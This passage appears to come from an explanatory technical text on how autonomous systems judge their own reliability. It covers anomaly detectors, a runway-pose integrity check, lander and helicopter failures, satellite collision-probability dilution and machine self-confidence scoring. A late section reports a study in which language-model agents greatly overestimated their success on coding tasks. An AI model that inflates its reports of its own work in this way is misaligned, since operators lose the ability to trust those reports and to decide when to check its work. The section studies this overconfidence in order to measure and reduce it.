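Another detector uses reconstruction error. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It learns to do this on familiar images, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests something new. The detector can miss a small unfamiliar object in a large scene. If the object covers 100 pixels of a million and the network gets each one wrong by 100 brightness units, the average error rises by only 0.01. The detector can also miss unfamiliar scenes that are smooth, such as an unbroken layer of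 smoke, because they are easy to rebuild even if the network has never processed one.

A third option is to flag images on which the members of an ensemble disagree. But the members usually share a design and a set of training images. If every fire in those images was bright and every harmless scene was dim, all the members may have learned to detect brightness. They would then all be wrong about the solar farm, and the image would not be flagged.

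Each detector also needs its own threshold, which engineers generally have to set using familiar images because they cannot collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar images and catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In every 1,000 images, it flags on average about ten familiar ones and 0.9 unfamiliar ones, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings are real. Operators who tire of the false warnings may raise the threshold, causing the detector to miss more unfamiliar images.

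### Checking a prediction against a known shape

A system can check its answer against a condition that any correct answer must meet, instead of judging whether the image is familiar. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built such a check at Stanford University, with support from an Airbus laboratory, and describe it in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their software works out an aircraft's position and orientation from a camera image of the runway. They added the check because the network may be both severely wrong and highly confident on unfamiliar images.

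The network locates the runway's four corners in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. For each corner, it produces a map of likely locations and takes their weighted average, which can fall between pixels. It also predicts separate standard deviations for the corner's horizontal and vertical positions. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true corner positions.

Using the runway's known dimensions, the software then searches for the aircraft position and orientation that best match the predicted corners. It gives less weight to corners with large standard deviations. The four corners supply eight numbers, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so two numbers are left over for checking.

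Valentin and colleagues borrowed the check from satellite navigation, where it is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A navigation receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. With more than four, it can test whether all the measured distances agree on one place. The runway software does the same with corners:

1. It projects the known corners back into the image from the estimated position.
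2. It takes the gap between each projected coordinate and the predicted one, with a correction for how the fit absorbs errors.
3. It divides each gap by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

If the network's predicted errors are accurate, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds a value x in a fraction e^(−x/2) of good images. A limit of 9.21 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

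Valentin and colleagues used a public set of runway images, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. With three standard networks, the average corner error was 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 for a conventional output layer. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The predicted errors were well calibrated but slightly too small, and they suggested widening them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. Without that correction, if true errors are 1.2 times the predicted ones, the total used in the check is 1.44 times too large, and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate becomes about 4 per cent.

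To test the check, the researchers simulated a failure in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both that far end and the correct near end, so the total becomes very large. The faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test used only one large, artificial fault, so it does not show how well the check would catch an error of 20 metres.

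The rejection rule printed in the paper is the wrong way round. It computes p, the chi-squared density at the total x, and rejects the prediction if p is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom the density is ½e^(−x/2), which falls as the disagreement grows. With a threshold of 0.01, the rule would therefore reject a good prediction with a total of 1 (density 0.30) and accept a bad one with a total of 20 (density 0.00002). The paper's text describes the opposite, an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, so the printed algorithm probably contains a slip. Reversing the inequality fixes it, but the false-alarm rate is then twice the threshold. Rejecting when e^(−x/2) is below the chosen false-alarm rate is simpler.

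Even the correct rule detects only errors that no position or orientation of the aircraft could explain. If all four corners shift equally in the same direction, the software fits a slightly rotated aircraft and detects almost no error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. Unfamiliar input could well produce such errors, since whatever causes an error at one corner may cause similar errors at the others.

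The check also cannot distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong map. In the 184-metre test, Valentin and colleagues moved the known position of the far end of the runway and left the predictions unchanged. If an airport moved the end of its runway and nobody updated the database, the software would reject correct predictions.

### A correct altitude reading, discarded

The Hakuto-R lunar lander, operated by the Tokyo company ispace, crashed in April 2023 after its software made this kind of mistake. The lander had two ways to determine its altitude. Its software calculated how high it should be from motion tracked by an inertial measurement unit, and a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the two agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater. There the ground dropped away, and the measured altitude rose by three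 kilometres.

The software treated the jump as a fault in the rangefinder, which was in fact working, and ignored its readings from then on. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, called this a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". According to MENews247's *Flight data analysis confirms ispace's Hakuto-R Mission 1 lunar lander crash-landed* (2025), the software estimated an altitude of zero when the lander was still about five kilometres up, and the craft ran out of fuel.

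ispace (2023) traced the design fault partly to a change of landing site after the critical design review of February 2021. The team ran many landing simulations, but these did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The software's rule was reasonable for level ground, where a sudden jump of three kilometres would almost certainly mean a broken sensor. It became dangerous when the route crossed a crater rim.

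If two measurements disagree, the software can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A third independent measurement would have allowed a majority vote. Even without one, the software could have kept testing the rangefinder after the jump. A broken sensor tends to give stuck or erratic values, whereas a working one would have shown the altitude falling at the lander's rate of descent.

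### A flight over featureless sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had the opposite problem on Mars, because its main source of information failed and nothing could replace it. A downward-facing camera tracked rocks and ridges, and the software estimated the helicopter's speed and position from their apparent motion. Engineers designed the system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. On its 70th flight, in December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024).

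Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. It had probably hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways too fast, then tilted so sharply that all four rotor blades snapped.

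The investigators had no witnesses or flight recorder, and Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said several scenarios fit the data. He called the lack of surface texture the most likely cause. Steep local slopes may also have contributed, he told SpaceNews.

Counting tracked features is a simple way to detect unfamiliar ground, and here it would have given a clear warning about a second after the descent began. But a detector is useful only if the machine can do something safe when it triggers, and by then the aircraft had about 12 seconds of flight left and no second way to measure sideways speed well enough to land.

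### How worse data can silence an alarm

In orbital collision avoidance, the score can mislead even when every sensor works and every calculation is correct. Before two objects pass each other, software estimates their paths and computes the probability that they will collide. If that probability is above a threshold, the satellite moves.

Because the objects usually pass at high speed, analysts can reduce the problem to a flat plane at right angles to their relative motion. Let d be the estimated miss distance in that plane, s the standard deviation of the position error in each direction, and R the combined radius of the two objects. If s is much larger than R, the collision probability is roughly the bell curve's height at distance d, which is e^(−d²/2s²) / (2πs²), multiplied by the target's area, πR². This gives

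P ≈ (R² / 2s²) × e^(−d²/2s²).

If R = 20 metres and d = 200 metres, a position error of 100 metres gives a probability of 0.02 × 0.135 = 0.0027, well above the common threshold of 1 in 10,000. An error of 10 kilometres gives 0.000002, which doesn't trigger the alarm even though the encounter is no safer.

As s grows from a small value, the exponential term raises the probability, because a collision becomes more compatible with the data. The probability peaks at 0.0037 when s equals d/√2, or 141 metres. Beyond that, the curve spreads over a larger area, so a smaller share of it falls on the small target. Specialists call this decline probability dilution.

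Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, calculated how dilution affects satellite collision alarms. If the position error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the computed collision probability can never exceed 0.5 per cent, even when the data indicate a direct collision. The analyst will therefore always compute at least 99.5 per cent confidence that the satellites are safe. Such ratios are normal, because position errors are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are metres across.

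A low threshold helps only until the error grows too large. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold of 0.00044, the level at which a NASA team classed an encounter as high risk. For two objects on a head-on course, the alarm would sound 91.2 per cent of the time when the error was ten times their combined radius, and 64.8 per cent when it was 20 times. Above about 34 times, or about 170 metres for a combined radius of five metres, it would never sound.

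Dilution doesn't make sense here because s describes the quality of the tracking data, which has no effect on the satellites' paths. It would make sense if s described real randomness in those paths. For example, firing a badly controlled thruster on a satellite heading for a collision would probably save it.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argued that dilution is one case of a general fault they called false confidence. Their theorem, published in a Royal Society journal in 2019, covers any method that expresses uncertainty about a fixed quantity as an ordinary continuous probability distribution with a bounded density. For any such method, there is always some false statement to which it will almost always assign a high probability. More precisely, for any true value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that excludes θ, yet the method gives A a probability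 of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction p of repeated experiments.

The proof relies on the density being bounded, so a small enough region around the true value will nearly always receive less than α of the probability. The claim that the true value lies outside that region then receives more than 1 − α, even though it is false.

Suppose an altimeter's errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres and the true altitude is 500 metres. The statement "the altitude is not within 5 centimetres of 500 metres" is false, but the usual calculation always gives it a probability of at least 99.6 per cent. This would harm nobody, because nobody acts on that statement. The theorem matters when people care about the small region, as they do when it represents a collision. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether false confidence affects a statement of practical interest.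 *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) finds false confidence in a problem related to Fieller's theorem, which concerns the ratio of two averages.

Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one. When poor data give little support to a collision, the remaining belief has to go to "no collision". They propose a stricter standard, due to Martin and Liu, under which a false statement may receive a belief of 1 − α or more at most a fraction α of the time. Ordinary confidence regions meet this standard, so an operator can draw an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and move the satellite whenever the two ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, this limits the long-run collision rate to 0.227 per cent of encounters, provided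 that the position errors follow a bell curve with the stated spread.

### Replies and alternatives

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agreed that the usual calculation misleads but defended using a distribution. Their alternative, a confidence distribution, starts from how often each estimated distance would occur for a given true distance. They simulated objects with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true miss distance of 1.99, so the objects just collided. As measurement noise increased, the usual method gave higher and higher confidence in safety. The confidence distribution gave more than 95 per cent confidence in safety in only about 5 per cent of simulated cases.

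This does not contradict the theorem, although Balch and colleagues list confidence distributions among the affected methods. Cunen and colleagues claim protection for statements about intervals, such as "the distance is greater than R", which is the statement an operator needs. The theorem's false statement can instead cover the whole range except a narrow band in the middle.

The confidence distribution also gives odd results. In the example with R = 20 metres, d = 200 metres and an error of 10 kilometres, its formula gives 99.98 per cent confidence in a collision. With such large errors, an estimate as close as 200 metres is very rare whatever the true distance, and the method treats that rarity as evidence for a collision. The method protects against false reassurance, but an operator could not read the number as the probability of a collision.

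A related proposal replaces the collision probability with a test on the miss distance. *Space Oddity?* (2021) set out the method, and Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) tried it on real encounters in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*. The test calculates the probability that measurement error alone would make the objects appear at least as far apart as observed if their true distance were exactly R. When errors are equal in all directions, this is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds (d − R)/s. The table compares this result with the collision probability for R = 20 metres and d = 200 metres.

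| Position error, s | Collision probability | Significance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.00003 | 0.0002 |
| 100 m | 0.0027 | 0.036 |
| 141 m | 0.0037 | 0.10 |
| 1 km | 0.0002 | 0.43 |
| 10 km | 0.000002 | 0.49 |

The significance probability rises towards one half as the tracking data get worse, so poor tracking cannot suppress an alarm based on it. Elkantassi and colleagues proved that it is never smaller than the collision probability, and it produces many more alarms. Among the cases they compared from a NASA dataset of 76,225 encounters, the collision probability reached 1 in 10,000 in 315, while the significance probability reached that level in 11,576. Raising the threshold for the significance probability to 0.1 cut its alarms to 5,246 but excluded 79 of the 315 cases flagged by the collision probability. The dataset contains no collisions, so it cannot show which method was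 right where they disagreed.

NASA's reply is based on the harm that extra alarms can cause. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, accept that a low, diluted probability is not evidence of safety. They still recommend treating it like any other low probability, because a manoeuvre has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster or lost scientific data, and should require positive evidence. They add that about 95 per cent of the debris large enough to destroy a spacecraft is too small to track, and operators accept that risk every day.

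They also counted how often each rule would require action, using about 11,000 past encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft. Two days before closest approach, the usual threshold required action in 48 cases. Replacing each diluted probability with the highest value that any smaller error would give, 0.0037 in the example above, raised the number to 95. Requiring that a 95 per cent error ellipse not touch the other object raised it to 364.

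These figures are a good reason not to move a scientific satellite at every uncertain encounter. The comparison with untracked debris is a weaker argument, because an operator can do nothing about an object that nobody can detect but can often get better measurements of one already in the catalogue. Balch and colleagues recommend doing this when an encounter is still several days away.

### Starlink's thresholds

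Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, moves its satellites far more readily. Its avoidance system is autonomous, so each extra manoeuvre takes less staff time, though no less fuel. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that a satellite manoeuvres when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. It also uses criteria based on miss distance.

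When two objects are on a head-on course and errors are equal in all directions, the chance that dilution keeps the alarm from sounding at a threshold T is 2Ts²/R², up to a maximum of one. The table gives the chance that the alarm does sound when the combined radius is 20 metres.

| Position error | Threshold 1 in 10,000 | Threshold 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 98% | 99.99% |
| 1 km | 50% | 99.9% |
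| 2 km | 0% | 99.4% |
| 10 km | 0% | 85% |
| 26 km | 0% | 0% |

The lower threshold does not remove dilution, but the alarm now keeps sounding until the error reaches nearly 26 kilometres, rather than 1.4. It also leads to a very large number of manoeuvres. Starlink satellites performed 207,152 between December 2025 and May 2026, a yearly rate of about 36 for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the total for the year to May at over 355,000. It also quotes Tommaso Sgobba, director of an international space safety association, who says that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and using up fuel. The rise in manoeuvres is hard to interpret because SpaceX lowered its threshold along the way, as de Selding pointed out about an earlier period in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance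 maneuvers between December and May*.

Even this threshold depends on realistic error estimates, and SpaceX complains that some operators publish overly optimistic ones. If the true error in the 200-metre example is 100 metres but the operator reports 30, the computed probability falls from 0.0027 to less than one in a billion, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A criterion based on miss distance can still catch such a case because it does not use the reported error.

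Small remaining risks also add up. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink may reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the risk estimate were accurate and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision across a million manoeuvres would be 63 per cent.

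The sum of many collision probabilities is uncertain. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman show that the standard collision probability assumes that, before any tracking, every miss distance and direction in the plane is equally likely. Nobody has shown that real encounters are spread this evenly. Morris and colleagues added up the probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024 and got 0.012, but they warn against reading this as 12 collisions in every 1,000 such missions. A collision probability can still help an operator decide which encounters to avoid, even if the sum of many does not predict how often satellites will collide.

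## Assessing the chances of a whole task

Adding up risks is also difficult within a single mission, because the total depends on how errors are related, which confidence scores alone don't measure. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 predictions on a trip, each with a well-calibrated confidence score of 0.95, and any error ends the trip. If the errors are independent, the chance of arriving is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. If they all come from one cause, such as a dirty lens, they occur together and the chance is 95 per cent. If no two errors ever fall on the same trip, every trip contains exactly one, and the chance is zero.

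A robot may also recover from some errors. If errors are independent and it can correct four out of five, its chance of arriving rises from 36 to 82 per cent. But it can fail even if all its predictions are correct, for example because the only road to its destination is flooded. Engineers forecasting a whole task therefore have to estimate how the full sequence of actions is likely to end.

### Five factors of self-confidence

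In early systems of this kind, designers entered by hand how far a machine could be trusted in each situation. A group centred on the University of Colorado Boulder wanted the machine to compute this itself. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defined machine self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals, after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution.

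Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) splits that judgement into five factors. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account, including detailed methods for computing two of the factors.

| Factor | Question | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Is the plan likely to give acceptable results? | Worked out |
| Solver quality | Is the planning software good enough for this task? | Worked out |
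| Model quality | Does the system's model of the world match what it observes? | Early version tested on robots |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the system's version of the task match what the user wants? | Proposed |
| Past experience | How did earlier attempts at similar tasks go? | Proposed |

Their running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A dispatcher who knows nothing about the software has to decide whether to send the truck. The software treats the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The truck might get 1,000 points for reaching its destination, lose 1,000 if the gang catches it, and lose 100 for each step on the road. A planner then looks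 for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

Outcome assessment and solver quality take this model as given, which makes them easier to compute. The other three factors concern whether the model is right. Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for checking that a model includes everything the user cares about. Past experience could help identify facts that the designers left out. For example, if high fuel prices led the gang to wait in ambush instead of giving chase, reports from other trucks might reveal it.

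### Scoring the outcome

Outcome assessment has four steps:

1. The software simulates the task many times under its policy and records the result of each run, such as the total reward.
2. The user sets a minimum acceptable result. With the rewards above, a minimum of zero means that the truck must arrive within ten steps and avoid capture.
3. The software adds up the amounts by which runs exceed the minimum and divides by the number of all runs, which gives the average gain, G. It does the same for the runs that fall short, which gives the average shortfall, S.
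4. It takes the ratio G/S and converts it to a score of (G − S) / (G + S).

The score is 1 if no run falls short, −1 if no run exceeds the minimum, and 0 if gains and shortfalls balance. The ratio comes from finance, where analysts use it to judge investments whose returns do not follow a bell curve.

In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, the result is either 25 or −5, with equal probability, and the minimum acceptable result is zero. G is 12.5 and S is 2.5, so G/S is 5 and the score is 10/15, or 2/3.

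The score is not a probability of success, since the task in this case fails to reach the minimum half the time. Engineers therefore can't test the calibration of a score of 2/3 by checking whether two-thirds of such tasks succeed. A simpler version counts the runs on each side of the minimum and ignores how far they are from it. If a share p of runs succeed, this version's score is 2p − 1, which engineers can convert back to a probability and check with the Brier score.

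Israelsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a likely small gain combined with a rare disaster can get the same score as a mild spread of results. The table compares their case with an invented one, using the standard score, the version that counts runs, and a version that squares every gain and shortfall before averaging.

| Possible results | Chance of falling short | Standard score | Counting runs | Squaring |
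|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or −5, equally likely | 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 10 (99% of runs) or −198 (1%) | 1% | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.60 |

The standard score is the same for both tasks. Counting runs gives the task with the rare disaster a much better score than the other, while squaring gives it a much worse one. Israelsen and colleagues suggest squaring as one remedy, but note that users would find the result harder to interpret. Another option is to repeat the calculation with different minimums. At a minimum of −10, the first task scores 1 and the second 0.83, which shows that the second can go badly wrong.

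None of these versions helps if the disaster never appears in the simulation. With 25 runs, an event with a probability of 1 per cent has a 78 per cent chance of never occurring, in which case the second task would score a perfect 1. A hazard missing from the model will not appear in any number of runs.

### Hard task or poor planner?

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the plan is bad. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck on an easy road network, but stopped the planner before it finished. Every run earned less than zero, so the outcome score was −1. The score was a correct forecast for this plan, but a dispatcher might have concluded from it that the roads were impassable.

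Solver quality compares the onboard planner with a trusted one that uses more time or computing power, which separates the two explanations. The trusted planner is usually too slow to run on the vehicle, so engineers run it in advance on many example tasks and train a model to predict the rewards it would earn on a new task. For the truck, they used 341 randomly generated road networks.

The software on the vehicle simulates its own planner and compares the resulting reward distribution with the other planner's. It calculates the Hellinger distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It then takes the gap between the average rewards as a fraction of the whole reward range, and multiplies the distance by the square root of that fraction. The result, M, is given a negative sign if the onboard planner has the lower average reward. The solver score is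 2 / (1 + e^(−5M)), which ranges from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 means the planners are equally good.

Suppose the distance is 0.6, rewards span 4,000 points and the onboard planner averages 400 points fewer than the trusted one. Then M is −0.6 × √0.1 = −0.19, and the score is 0.56. The formula printed in the paper divides M by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5, and subtracts the averages in the opposite order. Both must be errors, because the text says the score is close to its limits when M reaches 1 or −1 and falls when the onboard planner does worse.

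The tests compared planners that looked different numbers of steps ahead. On a network of 13 junctions, looking ahead six to ten steps worked about as well as the trusted planner's nine. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted planner looked ahead 25 steps, planners that looked ahead seven or ten did very badly. A dispatcher who had watched the truck succeed on the small network would have had no reason to expect this. Oddly, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83 on the large network. The researchers suggest that planners that looked a moderate number of steps ahead delayed in order to avoid capture and lost points for staying on the road.

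### An uncrewed aircraft in the wind

In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied outcome assessment to a simulated 2.6-kilogram aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. A neural network, trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements, predicted how the aircraft would move. A planner used these predictions to choose a new action every second.

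A total reward would mean little to the person launching the aircraft, so the researchers scored three outcomes separately: the battery charge left, the time to the first target and the number of targets visited. The user could set a minimum for each. The researchers simulated 25 missions in still air and 25 in a steady wind of 7 metres per second. The table gives the average results, with standard deviations in brackets.

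| Outcome | Still air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The software converts each score into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". For finishing with at least 40 per cent of the battery, the label was "very good" in still air and "very bad" in wind. For visiting at least three targets, it was "very good" in still air, but wind cut the chances to about even. The average number of targets fell only from 3 to 2.5, but the score reflected the wider spread of results in wind, where some flights visited no targets and others visited four.

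But the labels can mislead. "Very good" covers every score above 0.5 and is supposed to mean that success is highly certain. The case above with results of 25 and −5 would get this label despite failing half the time. Reaching the first target within 20 seconds was also rated "very good" in the wind, although the researchers report that the aircraft sometimes needed almost the whole minute. It would be safer to show the operator both the label and the share of simulated runs that met the minimum.

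Each assessment took 46.7 seconds of simulation on a laptop with a graphics processor, and the scoring took less than a thousandth of a second. That delay is acceptable before launch, but if the wind changed at take-off, a new assessment would be ready with only 13 seconds of the mission left. Conlon and colleagues point out that a ground robot can stop while it reassesses, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air.

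The experiment shows that the score responds to wind when the simulation includes the right wind. The researchers did not compare the forecasts with real flights, so the accuracy of the scores outside the simulator is unknown.

### Updating a forecast during the task

A forecast made before departure can become outdated when debris blocks a route or a wheel fails. Repeating all the simulations at regular intervals would waste computing power if nothing had changed. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that repeats them only when its observations don't match its model. Comparing the two also gives a first working version of the model-quality factor.

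The test uses a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes no more likely than the one observed. Suppose the model predicts a 70 per cent chance that the robot will be in one grid square, 25 per cent for the next and 5 per cent for a third. The index is 0.05 if the robot is in the third square and 0.30 if it is in the second. The software calculates an index for each quantity the designers chose to monitor and takes the lowest. If this is below a set limit, the robot runs new simulations and sends the operator a new outcome score.

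The index responded to unexpected observations in both simulated and live navigation tests. The limit needs to be set carefully because unlikely readings also occur when the model is right. With a limit of 0.05 and three independent quantities, about one reading in seven would trigger a new assessment, which means eight or nine in a mission of 60 readings. That might be acceptable for a slow-moving rover, but not for the aircraft if each assessment took 47 seconds.

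### Do the reports improve delegation?

Two online experiments found that people delegate better when they receive such reports. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises one in which 255 paid participants acted as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. Each decided 40 times whether to send the truck or cancel the delivery. They lost many points if the gang caught a truck they had sent, and few if they cancelled. Participants who received the outcome score, the solver score or both scored clearly higher than those who received neither. The reports had a weaker effect on how much people said they trusted the truck, and almost none on how long they took to decide.

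The other experiment let people share control. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people to guide a simulated robot past obstacles and craters. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Driving by hand cost them a small part of their bonus, and they lost all of it if the robot fell into a crater. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence, calculated from 100 simulated runs, on a five-step scale. For other participants, the report was random.

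Accurate reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports. Participants also abandoned more tasks, perhaps because they took low reported confidence as a sign that the task was difficult. They drove more themselves when reported confidence was low and let the robot drive more when it was high. Their stated trust in the robot rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

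However, participants tended to follow the reports even when they were random. People who cannot judge a task themselves may be unable to notice a bad report, so an overconfident robot could lead them to delegate the tasks it will fail. The researchers left random reports out of their analysis of failures, so they did not measure how much harm bad reports caused. Both experiments used short, simple tasks and participants recruited online. Trained operators might rely on the reports less.

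### When agents forecast their own success

FaMSeC needs a simulator of the task, which many AI agents do not have. It is much easier to ask a language model how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. The agents were large models rather than edge systems, but they also had to forecast the result of many dependent steps.

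One copy of each model tried to fix the software, and a second copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the code but not run tests. It made estimates before the work began, when the work was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete, and after the work ended. The table compares the average estimates with the actual success rates.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three-quarters done | Finished |
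|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates were too high in all but one column. Gemini's average estimate before starting a task was 0.99. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, whereas only 11 per cent of those for successful tasks were below 0.3.

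The estimates moved towards the true rates during the work, but they fell by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successful attempts, by 46 percentage points compared with 38 on failed ones. An agent set to ask for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted good work about as often as bad.

Estimates made after the work ranked successes above failures only slightly more often than chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made beforehand did a little better, at 0.53 to 0.64, despite using less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. With only 100 tasks, the differences between individual methods were not statistically significant.

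Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the overconfidence. In one case, the reviewer asked about correctness gave a one-line fix an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 per cent after noticing that another part of the program would still discard the new data, and the fix failed. Looking for bugs lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

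For GPT, though, the bug hunt lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally. Platt scaling, which needs only past results, cut the calibration error to 0.01. It could not improve the ranking, so the corrected estimates would mostly have stayed close to the average success rate of 35 per cent. An operator could use them to decide whether to employ the agent, but not to choose which solutions to check. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt also seemed to improve the ranking, to 0.57 and 0.64.

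Comparing different models did not solve the problem, because an operator could not treat agreement as confirmation. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were right.

Training may work better than prompting. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method in which an agent attempts each task several times and states its confidence at every step. Training then rewards confidence that matches the attempt's final result rather than the correctness of the current step. The attempts are already part of the agent's reinforcement learning, so they provide the success labels without extra work. The paper reports that, after this training, a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of success or failure across several environments.

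A robot can forecast its chance of success by tracking whether the assumptions behind its design still hold, for example that the floor is level. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates the probability that this forecast is correct. The robot could then ask for help when it expects to fail or when its forecast of success is unreliable.

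## Deciding whether to act, ask or fall back

A forecast of failure is not enough reason for a machine to ask for help, because asking takes an operator's time, waiting for an answer can do harm, and the operator may also be wrong. If the machine's confidence scores are accurate, it can estimate the expected loss from acting, asking and falling back, and choose the option with the lowest.

### A threshold derived from costs

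Suppose the wildfire satellite can either send an alert on its own judgement or hold the images for its operators. Let p be the probability that its judgement is right, and L the cost of an error. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c for the operator's time and d for the delay. If the operator is right with probability h, asking also costs (1 − h)L on average for the operator's own errors. Acting is cheaper than asking when

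(1 − p)L < c + d + (1 − h)L,

which simplifies to

p > h − (c + d)/L.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the operators can set the cost of an error at 100 and set the other costs relative to it. If a question costs 1, a 40-minute wait costs 4 and the operators are right 97 per cent of the time, asking has an expected cost of 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. The satellite should then act alone when p exceeds 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

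| Situation | Cost of asking | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 8 | 0.92 |
| Delay costs 30 | 34 | 0.66 |
| Operators are right 90% of the time | 15 | 0.85 |

Less reliable operators lower the threshold because their answers are worth less.

This extends Chow's rule, which comes from a cost-based model that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits to Chow (1970). In Chow's version, an error costs 1 and rejecting a case (declining to decide it) costs a fixed amount. The system should decide only if the probability that its best answer is correct exceeds one minus the rejection cost. With a rejection cost of 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), that probability must exceed 0.8. The satellite's rejection cost is 8/100, or 0.08, which again gives a threshold of 0.92.

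Asking is never worthwhile if its cost is too high. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that, with two possible answers, rejecting must cost less than half as much as an error, because a random guess is right half the time. For the satellite, that limit is a delay cost of 46.

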